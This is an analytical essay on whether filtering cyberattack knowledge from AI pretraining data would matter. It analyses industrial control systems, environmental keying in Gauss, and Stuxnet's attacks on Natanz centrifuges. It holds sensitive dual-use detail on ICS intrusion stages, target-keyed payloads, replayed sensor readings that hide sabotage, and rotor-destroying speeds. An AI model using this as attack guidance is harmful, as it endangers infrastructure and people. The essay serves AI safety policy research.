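# Target-specific knowledge in cyberattacks and the limits of filtering AI training data

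## The argument, and the background it needs

In pretraining filtering, developers of large language models leave chosen text out of the data on which they first train a model, so that the model never learns what the text contains. Researchers have tried this on weapons-related biology, and some people have proposed it for offensive cybersecurity. If a developer thoroughly removed dangerous cyber knowledge from the training data, what would an attacker who used the model still lack?

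One answer is that a serious attack on a power station or chemical plant depends on facts about that particular plant, which no textbook contains and nobody can work out from textbooks. The standard example is Stuxnet, a malicious program built to wreck uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. Its makers knew that plant in great detail. If the training data never contained such facts, filtering it would change little about what an attacker lacks.

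The argument depends on what kind of knowledge an attacker needs. General technique covers methods that work on many systems, whatever their make or owner, such as tricking an employee into giving up a password. Product knowledge covers facts about a particular make of device, program or protocol that are true wherever it is used. Target-specific knowledge covers facts about one particular network, plant or organisation, including its layout, settings, passwords and physical process. An engineer who moves from one waterworks to another keeps the general technique and product knowledge but has to learn the new site's pipes, pumps and alarm limits.

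### From the office network to the machinery

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and networks that run physical equipment, as opposed to the office IT that handles email and accounts. The US standards agency NIST describes OT in terms of the control loop in its 2023 guide to securing such systems. A sensor measures something physical, such as the pressure in a pipe, and passes the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with a target value, called the set point, and sends a correction to an actuator, such as a valve, motor or breaker, which carries it out. The loop repeats every few milliseconds or every few minutes, depending on the process.

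The controller is usually a programmable logic controller, or PLC, a small industrial computer that the plant's engineers program for a particular job. *Assets*, a catalogue of industrial devices from the American research organisation MITRE, describes PLCs as running customised programs, so two plants can buy the same PLC and have it do entirely different things. The manual contains product knowledge, while the program that the engineers loaded is target-specific.

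People work with the controllers through more ordinary computers. Operators monitor pressures, speeds and alarms and change settings through a display called the human-machine interface. Where the equipment is spread over many sites, as with a pipeline or a power grid, a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system collects the readings at a control centre, feeds the displays there and sends commands back out. Writers often use "SCADA" loosely for the operators' screens as well. Engineers program and maintain the controllers from engineering workstations. According to MITRE, these are typically standard desktop hardware running an operating system such as Windows and specialised control software. A data historian stores the plant's measurements over time, and it commonly needs a connection to the corporate network because business analysts use the data too.

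An attack on a plant therefore tends to begin in the office. *The Global State of Security in Industrial Control Systems* (2021) lists social engineering, the manipulation of people, as the most common and most successful way in. From there the intruder crosses to the OT network and finally acts on the physical process. The first step takes little originality, because the first machine an intruder meets is an ordinary Windows system, for which ready-made attacks exist (*Towards Realistic Threat Modeling*, 2018). After that, the intruder typically needs extensive reconnaissance (gathering facts about a target, before an intrusion or from inside the network) to learn how this network is laid out and what the next step requires. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, treats the physical equipment as a layer with its own vulnerabilities, separate from software flaws, and an attacker has to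 understand both.

Assante and Lee (2015), in *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain*, divide a campaign against an industrial control system into two stages. The first looks like ordinary espionage, in which the attackers break in, maintain their access and copy documents. In the second, they develop an attack for the particular plant, usually working off-site with stolen data. They test it on similar or identical equipment, which they may have to acquire, and then deliver it. A long time can pass between the stages. Attackers can skip the first stage if they find a control system exposed to the internet or have already stolen the plant's documents from a supplier.

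The weapon also has two parts. The penetration component gets it into the system, and the payload does what the attacker wants done there, such as copying files, erasing disks or speeding up a motor. Most penetrations exploit flaws that are already public, including some that already have a fix. They rely mostly on general technique and product knowledge, but also require some local facts, such as which staff have remote access and whose password works. The knowledge needed to write a payload varies far more. An attacker can write a program that erases a company's disks while barely understanding the company, but writing one that breaks a particular machine while the operators' screens look normal requires process comprehension, which is an understanding of what the plant physically does and how its controllers govern it.

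### What training puts into a model, and what filtering takes out

A language model first learns to predict text, in a stage called pretraining. The developer runs an enormous collection of documents through the model, which predicts each next word or fragment of a word. An algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make later predictions more accurate. Facts and skills that improve the predictions end up spread across the weights, which makes them hard to remove. Later training mostly shapes how the model uses what it learned in pretraining, for instance by teaching it to refuse certain requests.

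Filtering happens before pretraining. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a version in which a classifier (a program that sorts text) scores every document for harmfulness. The developer discards documents that score above a chosen threshold and pretrains a model from scratch on the rest. A stricter threshold makes the model safer but also removes some useful knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) first ran a keyword search, which takes little compute, and sent only documents with at least two suspect terms to the classifier. The alternatives to filtering are applied after pretraining. Refusal training changes the model's responses but leaves the knowledge in place, while unlearning is an attempt to remove the knowledge from the trained weights. Filtering avoids the difficulty of editing weights, but it can remove only what is in the collected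 documents to begin with.

In-context information is what a model reads while working, such as the user's prompt, a pasted document, or the output of a search or command. It doesn't need to be in the training data. O'Brien and colleagues found that their models could still use biology that had been filtered out of their training data when a passage in the context contained it. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could exploit alignment methods, states the general rule that a model cannot generate information absent from pretraining unless later training or the context supplies it.

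That rule is right for a telephone number but less obviously right for a theorem, which a capable model might prove from others it did learn. Knowledge is derivable, as the term is used here, if someone can work it out by reasoning from general knowledge, without observing the particular case. The argument against filtering relies on two claims about derivability. The first is that facts about a plant are not derivable, so a model that never read them cannot produce them unaided. The second is that methods of attack are at least partly derivable, so filtering them out of the training data may not stop a model from arriving at them.

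### The four premises

Set out in full, the argument runs on four premises:

1. Serious attacks need target-specific knowledge.
2. That knowledge is not derivable.
3. It is largely absent from the text on which developers train models.
4. The general technique that remains is either derivable, or too bound up with ordinary programming and defence for a filter to remove.

Most support for the claim that attackers need target knowledge comes from people who write for defenders. Assante and Lee hold that attackers must become "intimately aware of the process being automated" and of the engineering decisions behind it. Niskin (2025), in *Webs of Deception*, notes that the people who maintain a plant often live near it, whereas a foreign intruder has to discover and map it through a screen on the other side of the world. These are practitioners' judgements, not based on a count of cases. Assante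 and Lee also limit their claim to attacks with a significant and predictable physical effect. They rate simply disrupting a control system as significantly easier. Disruption can still be serious for people who lose their water or electricity, so whether a serious attack requires this much target knowledge depends largely on what counts as serious.

The knowledge cannot be derived because it depends on choices made at each site. Assante and Lee explain that the process and the engineering behind it shape the components of a control system, in configurations peculiar to the site. An outsider may be able to use physics to estimate what pressure a vessel can bear, but not to work out which valve the engineers wired to which output or what password somebody chose. This does not make the knowledge secret, since a fact that nobody could deduce may still be easy to look up.

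Whether the facts are missing from training text is a separate, empirical question. Network diagrams and controller programs normally sit on a company's own machines, where the software that gathers public web pages for training can't reach them. But Assante and Lee also warn that attackers can learn a tremendous amount about a target from the open internet before they touch any of its systems, and that a significant amount of information about the industrial process sits on corporate networks, which are less well protected than the plant's own. Only the openly published part could have reached a training set. The premise includes the word "largely" because the size of that part can't be worked out from first principles.

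Published opinion divides most clearly over general technique. The premise offers two grounds here and needs only one of them. The first is entanglement. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, describe hazardous and benign knowledge in dual-use fields (those that serve both good and harmful ends) as sharing vocabulary, concepts and causal structure. In their most direct measurement, which comes from biology, 43% of ordinary virology questions fell within the region inside one model that held 90% of the hazardous ones. That overlap is large, but it doesn't establish how much there is between, say, network administration and network intrusion. Anthropic calls it an open question how far targeted filtering of dual-use information is possible. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) grants that filters are hard to get right for such material but still favours them,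 arguing that safeguards added after pretraining are not yet robust or effective.

*On excluding dangerous information from training*, a forum post by a writer with a background in cybersecurity, clearly states the contrary view. It argues that offensive knowledge is narrow and self-contained, and that a classifier could easily pick out catalogues of known flaws, exploitation methods and attackers' tools. A commenter objected that a model ignorant of security would write insecure code. The writer replied that programmers need to know the common mistakes and how to avoid them, but not how exploits defeat the protections that compilers and operating systems add automatically. This seems a good answer for the specialised material.

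It does much less against derivability, the possibility that a model could work out attack techniques for itself. Another commenter raised this worry, and the post's author agreed that it deserved emphasis. The author had already acknowledged in the post that a strong enough model could invent the techniques, but expected this to come late. Models have improved a lot since then. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the developer of this broadly capable language model called it "strikingly capable" of finding and exploiting flaws in existing code, and restricted its release. If attack technique follows from being good at programming, we would expect a general model to have this skill. This is weak evidence on its own, because the model was presumably also trained on plenty of text about security.

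The four premises do not include product knowledge, such as how a particular make of controller works. Anyone who wants to manipulate that controller has to learn this from somewhere, but it is neither a general method nor a fact about one plant. The argument has only those two categories, so it omits a body of text that a filter might conceivably remove.

### Two conclusions that can come apart

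People can draw two different conclusions from the premises. The reassuring one is that an attacker who has a model but lacks the plant's details is not much closer to breaking anything, because those details are scarce and the model cannot supply them. This affects how worried to be. The pessimistic one is that filtering has little to remove, because the plant's details were never in the training data and filtering either cannot remove the general technique or cannot keep it out. This affects which safeguards are worth adopting.

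The pessimistic conclusion about filtering depends heavily on the claim about general technique. If a filter could cleanly remove general technique from the training data, and the model could not reconstruct it, filtering would still accomplish a lot, however scarce facts about particular plants were.

The reassuring conclusion assumes that target knowledge is necessary, cannot be derived and is missing from the training text. It also relies on an unstated premise that the model has no other way to get that knowledge. This is true of a chatbot answering from its weights alone, but it might not be true of an agent, meaning a model that runs tools and reads their output. An agent inside a plant's network could get the target knowledge by reading the configuration files, much as a human intruder would. The pessimistic conclusion would still hold, since no filter on the training data could have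 removed files that were never in it.

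## What makes knowledge non-derivable

A model may be able to work out a fact it has never read, depending on which of the three layers of knowledge the fact belongs to. A school's heating system gives a harmless example of each. General technique includes trying the caretaker's email password on the heating controls, because people reuse passwords. Product knowledge includes the fact that this make of thermostat reports temperatures in tenths of a degree, so a reading of 195 means 19.5 degrees. Target-specific knowledge includes the fact that thermostat 14 is in the music room.

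To turn up the heat in the music room, a stranger would need to know the password trick, that the temperature is in tenths of a degree, and where thermostat 14 hangs. The stranger could think of the password trick unaided. The manufacturer chose the unit arbitrarily, so the stranger would have to look it up in the manual or infer it from a few readings. Nobody could deduce the thermostat's location.

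### How much uncertainty reasoning leaves

Information theory offers a way to make this exact. Let T be a fact about a target, and let G be all the general knowledge that a reasoner brings to it. T is non-derivable from G to the extent that the reasoner is still uncertain about T after taking all of G into account. The symbol for this remaining uncertainty is H(T|G), and the unit is the bit. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss, or in any yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If T could take several values t, and each has probability p(t|G) in the light of G, then

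H(T|G) = −Σ p(t|G) log₂ p(t|G)

with the sum running over all the possible values. When G settles the question, one value has probability 1 and H(T|G) is zero. When G leaves N values equally likely, H(T|G) is log₂ N. A question whose answer is "yes" nine times in ten falls in between, at about 0.47 bits. So derivability comes in degrees, and it always depends on what the reasoner already knows.

Suppose an attacker needs thirty yes-or-no facts about a plant, such as whether valve 7 opens on a high signal and whether the backup pump starts by itself. Suppose also that general knowledge gives no reason to favour either answer, and that learning one fact gives no clue to the others. Then H(T|G), the uncertainty that general knowledge leaves about the target, is 30 bits. There are 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, equally likely combinations, and no reasoning can narrow them. A brilliant engineer who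 has never seen the plant can guess the right one no better than a beginner. But an engineer who can inspect the plant needs only thirty observations, because each one halves the number of combinations left.

Suppose that industry standards fix twenty-five of the thirty. That leaves five bits of uncertainty, or 32 combinations. Someone who knows the standards could prepare for all 32 without visiting the site.

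So a fact can be impossible to derive and still be very easy to get. The attacker in this example lacks access, and more intelligence would not make up for it. In real plants, intelligence can partly make up for missing access because facts are rarely independent. If one engineer wired all the valves, the first few probably predict most of the rest, and a good reasoner who notices the pattern can get by with far fewer than thirty observations. Intelligence helps an attacker choose what to look at and interpret the results, but the attacker still has to observe something first.

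H(T|G) also does not account for the effort needed to derive a fact. A theorem follows from its axioms, so by this measure someone who knows the axioms has no uncertainty about the theorem, even if the proof takes a century to find. Similarly, if a program's code is public, the code determines whether it contains a given flaw, although finding the flaw may take years. Zero uncertainty therefore means that a fact is derivable in principle. A more capable model will derive more such facts in practice, but it will do no better than a weak one on the thirty valves and pumps. This difference explains why improvements in models might affect general technique and target-specific knowledge so differently.

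### Secret, tacit and obscure knowledge

People who say that an outsider "couldn't know" something about a plant may mean several things besides non-derivability.

A fact is non-derivable if an attacker cannot deduce it and has to observe it or get it from someone who has. A fact is secret if somebody keeps it from others, which makes it harder to obtain in either of these ways. Many non-derivable facts are not secret. Nobody can deduce a waterworks' telephone number, for example, but the waterworks prints it on every bill. A secret can also be derivable, as when a company guards a method that any competent rival could reinvent. An administrator's randomly chosen password is both secret and non-derivable.

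Tacit knowledge is know-how that people cannot easily put into words. An experienced operator may hear that a pump is about to fail without being able to describe the sound. By contrast, anyone with access to a plant can write down its wiring in full. The distinction matters to a thief, because a stolen wiring diagram reveals the wiring but not how to recognize a failing pump by ear. Process comprehension probably draws on both tacit knowledge and facts that can be written down. Tacit knowledge can also be general, such as a good programmer's knack for guessing where a fault lies.

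Obscure knowledge is available to anyone who looks but familiar to few, like a footnote in the manual of a discontinued controller. It may well be non-derivable, but the footnote may be among the enormous amount of text a language model was trained on, and a model with a search tool may find it. Proving that nobody could deduce a fact therefore does not show that a model lacks it.

### Default passwords, templates and common practice

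Some facts are hard to assign to a single layer. A factory-default password is product knowledge, because the manufacturer sets the same one on every new unit and it usually appears in the manual. Whether a particular plant still uses that password is target-specific knowledge.

This case also shows a weakness in the measure. H(T|G) is an average, so it can be high even when an attacker's first guess has a good chance of being right. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one plant in five keeps the default password, and that the rest choose a new one with 40 bits of uncertainty. For an attacker who knows the default, the total uncertainty about a plant's password is 0.72 bits for whether the plant has changed it, plus four-fifths of 40 bits for what the new password might be. The total is 32.7 bits, slightly more than in the example of the thirty facts, yet the attacker gets into one plant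 in five at the first attempt. An attacker set on one particular plant will probably fail, but one who would accept any plant can try the default everywhere, and for this attacker 32.7 bits badly overstates the protection.

A plant built from a vendor's template resembles the worked example with standards. The template is product knowledge, and if it fixes twenty-five of the thirty facts, an outsider with a copy faces only 32 combinations. Such plants are real targets, but builders change things on site. If each of the twenty-five templated facts has a 2% chance of being different in the finished plant, the uncertainty rises from 5 bits to about 8.5, and roughly four plants in ten differ from the template somewhere. Crude disruption might still succeed with several details wrong, but an attack that needs every detail right would fail at those four in ten even if the attacker guessed the other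 five facts correctly.

An outsider can often guess parts of a network's layout when it follows common practice, and might reasonably expect the data historian to have its usual link to the office network. Riordan and Schneier (1998), in *Environmental Key Generation towards Clueless Agents*, note that the names of a company's machines often follow a theme, so an intruder who has seen machines called "saturn" and "jupiter" has reason to look for "neptune". But an outsider can't use common practice to guess the exceptions, such as a connection that someone opened for a contractor years ago and forgot to close. Checking guesses on a live network is also risky. Riordan and Schneier point out that someone who tries to learn a network in detail is likely to set off its intrusion detection system.

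### Encrypting a payload under a fact about the target

In all these cases a lucky or well-informed guess gets the attacker at least part of the way. Environmental keying is much stricter. The attacker encrypts a payload under a key computed from the target's own configuration, and leaves the key out of the program. The program collects local facts on each computer it reaches, computes a key from them and tries to decrypt the payload. This works only on the right computer, and anywhere else the payload remains unreadable, even to an analyst who has a complete copy of the program.

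The idea goes back to Riordan and Schneier, who were considering "mobile agents", ordinary programs that travel from computer to computer. The owner of each computer can inspect everything such a program carries, so it has no safe place to hide a key. Their solution uses a one-way function, or hash, which easily turns any text into a number but is infeasible to reverse. If h is the hash and N is the fact the program should look for, the programmer uses h(N) as the encryption key and stores only h(h(N)) in the program. When the program finds a candidate fact, it hashes the candidate twice and compares the result with the stored number. If they match, the candidate hashed once is the key. An analyst who reads the stored number learns neither the fact nor the key.

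In Riordan and Schneier's most innocent example, an inventor wants to search a patent database for a "smoke detector with snooze alarm" without revealing the idea to the database's owner. The inventor's program carries a hash of the phrase and compares it with a hash of every five-word sequence in the database. An owner who watches the search learns the idea only if the database already contains the phrase. Riordan and Schneier also foresaw a malicious use, a "directed virus" whose special instructions would run only inside one company's network, with the name of an internal machine as the key.

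A single machine name makes a fairly weak key, because an analyst can hash a long list of likely names and see whether one fits. Riordan and Schneier therefore suggest combining several names. Suppose the key depends on three names, in order, from an internal network of 1,000 machines. A program inside the network has a billion combinations to try, which is manageable. An outsider who has to consider a billion machine names from the whole internet faces 10²⁷ combinations. Being inside the network removes about 60 bits of uncertainty, which an outsider cannot remove by reasoning alone. Riordan and Schneier acknowledge that anyone who has both the program and the environment it is looking for can learn everything.

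The best-known real case is Gauss, an espionage program that the Russian security company Kaspersky announced in 2012. Kaspersky recorded more than 2,500 infections, most of them in the Middle East. According to Kaspersky's *The Mystery of the Encrypted Gauss Payload*, one module takes folder names from two places on the infected computer, forms every possible pair and adds a fixed string to each. It hashes each result, then hashes the output another 10,000 times. If the final hash matches a number stored in the program, the module has found the right pair, and it repeats the calculation on that pair with a different fixed string to get the decryption key. The target apparently has a program folder whose name begins with an unusual character, such as a tilde or a letter from the Arabic or Hebrew script. Kaspersky tried millions of combinations of known names without success, then asked the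 public for help. It noted that the encrypted section was large enough to hold a Stuxnet-like attack on industrial equipment, though nobody without the key could tell whether it did.

Kaspersky considered simple brute force infeasible. In *On Gauss* (2012), the cryptographer Matthew Green predicted that if the code was ever broken, it would be through exhaustive search or luck rather than weaknesses in the cipher. Kaspersky and Green probably had different searches in mind. Dark Reading's *Crypto Experts Called On To Crack Cyberspy Tool's Encryption* (2012) reports that the key is 128 bits long. Trying every key of that length is hopeless, but trying every plausible pair of names might be feasible.

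A volunteer project soon built a tool for this. SecurityWeek's *Hashcat Project Releases Tool to Help Crack Mysterious Gauss Payload* gives its speed as 489,000 candidates a second on one graphics card. At that rate, testing the 1.07 billion combinations of the thirty-fact plant would take 37 minutes, and testing a few million known names would take seconds. But testing every name of ten random letters from a thirty-letter alphabet would take about 38 years, even without pairing each name with a second folder. Hardware a hundred times faster would offset less than seven bits of uncertainty. Real names are not random letters, so an analyst who knew what sort of software the target ran could do far better, though the difficulty would still be knowing which names to try.

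The fact needed to unlock Gauss is in one way easier to work out than a plant's wiring. Analysts can test as many guesses as they like on their own machines, and they can recognise the right one because the stored number almost certainly fits only one plausible pair of names. An outsider guessing at a plant's wiring has no such check. But the designers of Gauss could choose a fact because it was hard to guess, while engineers don't choose a plant's wiring for that reason.

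Ten years later, *Use of Cryptography in Malware Obfuscation* (2022) reported no known decryption of the payload, and nobody appears to have announced one since. Somebody may have decrypted it privately. An intelligence agency that succeeded would have little reason to publish, and the owner of the target computer may already have had the necessary folder names.

The case of another program, USB Thief, suggests that access made the difference. Kaspersky's *TOP 10 unattributed APT mysteries* says that the security company ESET discovered USB Thief in 2016, and that the program computed its key from the unique ID of a USB stick and certain properties of the disk. No one could have deduced those values either. But they belonged to the stick that carried the program, so an analyst with that stick had what was needed to compute the key, and the published account explains that the final payload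 steals data.

The technique has since become fairly routine among attackers. MITRE ATT&CK's *Execution Guardrails*, part of a public catalogue of attackers' methods, lists a hacking group that computed a key partly from the serial number of the victim's disk volume, and a program that needs a specific machine name to decrypt important parts of itself. An intruder already on the machine can read either value quickly. MITRE advises defenders not to try to prevent environmental keying, partly because the keying may spare computers the attacker didn't mean to hit.

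Stuxnet also checked where it was before doing any damage. According to *A Survey of Stealth Malware* (2016), it compared the computer's configuration with the one it expected and held back its malicious components if the two differed, but it did not encrypt those components as Gauss did. Researchers could therefore take Stuxnet's code apart and read which features it checked for, so much of what its designers knew about their target is now public. *On Gauss* suggests that this experience is why Gauss's designers took more care.

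## What Stuxnet's authors had to know about Natanz

The plant at Natanz uses gas centrifuges to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope that reactors and bombs can use. Each centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas at close to vacuum pressure in a tall, thin rotor, and the heavier molecules gather at the wall. One centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so engineers pipe many of them together into a cascade, a series of stages that each contain centrifuges working in parallel. Slightly enriched gas passes to the next stage in one direction, and depleted gas passes in the other. Fresh gas enters at the feed stage, which lies between the two ends of the cascade.

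Iran's centrifuge at the time, the IR-1, descends from a European design that the Pakistani nuclear trafficker A. Q. Khan stole. According to Langner, Iran never managed to run it reliably, but could build replacements faster than the machines broke.

Stuxnet attacked these machines in two ways. The earliest known version raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges. *Stuxnet 0.5*, an analysis by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues for the security company Symantec, found that this version was in circulation by November 2007 and that its control servers had been registered two years earlier. Versions from 2009 and 2010 changed the speed of the rotors instead, and a Belarusian antivirus company found one of these in June 2010.

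### Two ways to break a rotor

The pressure attack worked through the plant's own protection system. A sensor on each centrifuge detects vibration. When a machine starts to shake, three fast valves cut it off from the rest, and engineers can replace it while the cascade keeps running. Because the IR-1 is so unreliable, the valves may cut off several machines in one stage at once, which raises the gas pressure there. Iran therefore fitted every stage with a relief valve that lets excess gas out into the dump system, normally used only to empty a cascade in an emergency. A small pressure controller opens the relief valve whenever the pressure passes a set point. Langner describes this arrangement as a workaround on top of a workaround. He thinks Iran probably didn't get it from Khan's network, since the Pakistani plants may never have needed it.

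The 2007 version took over the large Siemens controller that handles the valves and sensors of up to six cascades, or 984 centrifuges. It recorded 21 seconds of normal readings and replayed them in a loop on the operators' screens. Then it closed the valves on 110 of the 164 centrifuges in each cascade, including all those in the two stages at either end, where gas would normally leave. It left the feed stage open, so gas kept flowing in but couldn't get out. The relief valves, which were run by separate pressure controllers, would normally have released the gas. Langner's best guess is that Stuxnet changed the calibration of the pressure sensors so that these controllers treated any reading, however high, as normal.

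The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) gives the normal gas pressure at the rotor wall as 20 to 30 torr (ordinary air pressure is 760) and the pressure at which uranium hexafluoride solidifies at room temperature as about 130 torr. One of the conditions that ended the attack was a fivefold rise in pressure near the feed stage. Five times the normal wall pressure is 100 to 150 torr, a range that includes the pressure at which the gas solidifies. The solid can build up on the wall of a fast rotor and unbalance it enough to wreck the machine.

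The later version attacked the drives instead of the pressure. A frequency converter powers each centrifuge motor and sets its speed, and a smaller Siemens controller commands the converters of one cascade. The normal speed is 63,000 revolutions per minute. Stuxnet commanded 84,600 for fifteen minutes and then restored normal operation. About 27 days later, it commanded the converters down to 120 and back up over fifty minutes. A rotor vibrates as it passes through certain critical speeds and can break at any of them.

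It's uncertain how closely the motors followed these commands. Langner says they came practically to a stop. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) think the attack may have ended before the rotors had slowed by even 12,000 revolutions per minute, and that the fifteen-minute burst may also have ended before reaching its maximum.

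### General technique and product knowledge

Much of what impressed security researchers about Stuxnet had nothing to do with Natanz. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011), Symantec's main study of the later versions, lists four unpatched flaws in Microsoft software and two stolen digital certificates, which let Stuxnet's drivers pass as legitimate. The later versions spread by USB stick and across local networks. The 2007 version used no Microsoft flaws and spread only inside the project files of Siemens's engineering software, which engineers routinely copy between computers.

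Hiding sabotage behind a recording of normal readings is a general technique that a clever person could think of without knowing anything about Natanz. Doing it on a particular Siemens controller takes product knowledge. Langner stresses that at the controller level Stuxnet exploited no programming bugs, only legitimate product features, so its authors had to understand thoroughly how those products work. Anyone who can buy the equipment can study it. Falliere and colleagues guess that development took five to ten core programmers about six months, not counting testers and managers.

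The specifications of the IR-1 centrifuge are also product knowledge, which is easy to overlook because so few organisations have ever owned one. Khan disclosed its normal speed in a 2004 confession.

The speed that destroys the rotor follows by arithmetic. If a rotor of diameter d turns f times a second, its wall moves at

v = πdf

In *Stuxnet Worm Targets Automated Systems for Frequency Converters*, Albright and Stricker (2010) calculate that the rotor's wall moves at 443 metres per second when the rotor spins at 1,410 hertz (84,600 revolutions per minute), which implies a diameter of 10 centimetres. Albright, Brannan and Walrond put the limit of the rotor's high-strength aluminium at 440 to 450 metres per second, or 1,400 to 1,432 hertz for a rotor of that diameter. The 1,410 hertz in Stuxnet's code falls within that range. An engineer who knew the diameter and the alloy could have arrived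 at it without any information from inside the plant.

Some product knowledge about the IR-1 is much harder to get than this. The Institute for Science and International Security notes that nobody understands well what happens in a centrifuge whose valves stay shut for more than a few minutes, because operators avoid that state in normal operation. The gas left inside may heat up and cause further damage. Somebody would have to test this to find out, so some knowledge of the product, like knowledge of a particular plant, has to come from observation.

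### The facts that belonged to the plant

The two attacks relied on different facts about Natanz, and the speed attack relied on noticeably fewer.

| Fact about the plant | Pressure attack | Speed attack |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges per cascade and their division into stages | 164 in 15 stages, with the size of each stage | Only roughly: at least 33 drives on one controller |
| Cascades per controller | Up to six | One |
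| Relief valve and pressure controller on every stage | Essential | Not used |
| Model of controller | Essential | Essential |
| Makes of frequency converter | Not used | Essential |
| Labels of valves and sensors | Essential | Not used |
| Normal running | Weeks of steady operation, with a few recent valve movements | Rotor speed within a wide band |

An outsider could have worked out the layout of the cascade fairly closely, though people often cite it as the telling detail. Khan had supplied the 164-centrifuge design, which resembles Pakistan's. Langner's *Applying Aqazadeh's revelations to Stuxnet forensic analysis* (2011) recounts that Gholam Reza Aqazadeh, a former head of Iran's nuclear programme, said in a 2006 television interview that an IR-1 cascade had 15 stages. Scientists used this and other details he gave to calculate the ideal number of centrifuges for each stage.

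Langner compared their result with a list in Stuxnet's code and found essentially the same shape in reverse, with the largest stage, of 24 centrifuges, in tenth place instead of fifth. An exact reversal of the 15 stages would have put it eleventh, so the calculation was close but didn't match the list. Nobody could have worked out from the calculation which end Iran's engineers counted from, and an attacker has to know that to close the right valves by number.

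The plant's choice of equipment was harder to find out. Albright, Brannan and Walrond report that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visited Natanz regularly, did not know which frequency converters the plant used. Iran had not declared them, and had never let inspectors look at the control equipment closely enough to identify the exact controllers. The agency did know that Iran had acquired Siemens controllers of the same general type in 2002 or 2003 and had probably diverted them to the nuclear programme. An outsider might therefore have guessed the make of the controllers, but hardly the exact model or the frequency converters. The missing information amounted to perhaps two manufacturers' names and a model number, yet inspectors had not learned it in years of visits.

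These facts could also have been different, and some of them changed. Langner documents that Iran later altered the number of centrifuges and stages in a cascade, and says this would have made the pressure attack useless. The frequency converters also varied, and Albright and colleagues report that Iran bought them through smuggling networks from German, Turkish and other companies, switching suppliers several times. They suggest this might be why one module (a group of 18 cascades) was badly damaged while its neighbour showed no obvious damage. The neighbour may have had different controllers, or too few converters of the right makes to trigger the attack. They also allow that Iran may have quickly replaced the broken machines there. If the equipment did differ, knowing how one module was equipped was not enough to attack the next.

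The analysts' own difficulties are good evidence that such facts don't follow from general knowledge. They were specialists in control systems and centrifuges, and they had Stuxnet's code, which contained much of the designers' knowledge, but without seeing the pipes they could not agree on what some of the valves did. McDonald and colleagues thought that 25 "auxiliary valves" in each cascade controlled the flow of gas into or out of a stage, or the cascade as a whole. Langner objected, based on footage of a control-room screen, that the first fifteen were the relief valves. The Institute for Science and International Security was unsure whether the attack also closed the outlets at the ends of the cascade, so it worked through both possibilities. In one, pressure builds up throughout the cascade, and in the other, a brief surge just after the valves close causes the damage.

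### How Stuxnet recognised its target

Stuxnet infected around 100,000 computers, nearly all of which were not its targets. Falliere and colleagues describe how the later versions identified the targets. The code looked for one model of Siemens controller, a specific communications module, and at least 33 frequency converters made by Vacon of Finland or Fararo Paya of Tehran. It then monitored the converters for about 13 days and began the attack only if they had been running between 807 and 1,210 hertz.

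Albright and Stricker warned at the time that the type of converter did not prove the target was a centrifuge plant, since the same devices also drive equipment such as high-speed vacuum pumps. The frequencies were stronger evidence. After each slowdown, the code returned the motors to 1,064 hertz. In 2008, before the later versions of Stuxnet existed, an official who followed the programme had told their institute that this was the IR-1 centrifuge's nominal speed. Iran often ran the machines at about 1,007 hertz to reduce breakages, and the wide band of frequencies that the code checked for would have included this speed. In a February 2011 update, the institute judged that the code's list of stage sizes was perhaps the strongest evidence, because it was identical to that of an IR-1 cascade at Natanz.

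The 2007 version checked far more. Engineers give each valve and sensor a label, and Stuxnet read these labels in the project files on the engineering computer. According to McDonald and colleagues, it looked for module names from A21 to A28, a range that includes the publicly known Natanz modules A24, A26 and A28. It looked for up to 18 cascades per module, stages numbered 1 to 15, and no more centrifuges in each stage than its list allowed.

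Yet Stuxnet tolerated some variation. It accepted labels with a space, a hyphen, an underscore or nothing between their parts, cascades identified by letter or by number, and three schemes for numbering centrifuges. A cascade could have anywhere from 3 to 30 stage pressure sensors, though it had to have 163 or 164 centrifuge valves. The designers prepared for several possibilities, perhaps because they were unsure of these details, because the labels varied from one cascade to another, or because they expected Iran to change them.

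Stuxnet's authors left the most detailed facts about the plant out of the program. To move a valve, Stuxnet needed the valve's address in the controller's memory, and it read the addresses from the plant's project files once it got there. It scored each cascade on how well the configuration suited the attack and chose the best six of up to 18. It repeated the whole examination whenever an engineer loaded something new onto the controller. So Stuxnet, the standard example of an attack that required advance knowledge of its target, gathered a good part of the information it needed on arrival, by following rules that people who understood the plant had written beforehand.

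Even with the addresses, Stuxnet waited for normal conditions before it attacked. Each cascade had to have been running for at least three days or be shut down. One had to have run for more than 35 days, or all of them for a combined total of more than 297 days. Between three and seven of the first 21 auxiliary valves had to have opened in the previous two days. If Langner is right that most of these were relief valves, the designers knew that Iran had fitted them and roughly how often they opened.

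### Testing, and where the intelligence came from

Langner argues that the attackers must have built a working copy of an IR-1 cascade and run it on real uranium hexafluoride. He says the weapon was too complex to have any hope of working without thorough tests, and that changes of pressure or speed affect an empty centrifuge quite differently from a full one. The difference between empty and full centrifuges is hard to dispute. Whether the attackers needed thorough tests depends on how much failure they would accept, and the effort they put into staying hidden suggests they would accept very little. Falliere and colleagues, who worked from the software, infer only a test set-up with the right controllers, modules and peripherals.

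Journalists have since described something like Langner's mock-up. *The Stuxnet Story and Some Interesting Questions* (Rosenzweig, 2012) summarises a *New York Times* account in which the attackers tried the program on a specially built test bed, and officials displayed pieces of a wrecked centrifuge in the White House Situation Room. *More Stuxnet News* (Schneier, 2011) quotes an earlier report in the same newspaper that Israel had run centrifuges at its Dimona nuclear site that were virtually identical to Iran's. These accounts depend on what officials told reporters, but they agree with what Langner worked out from the code.

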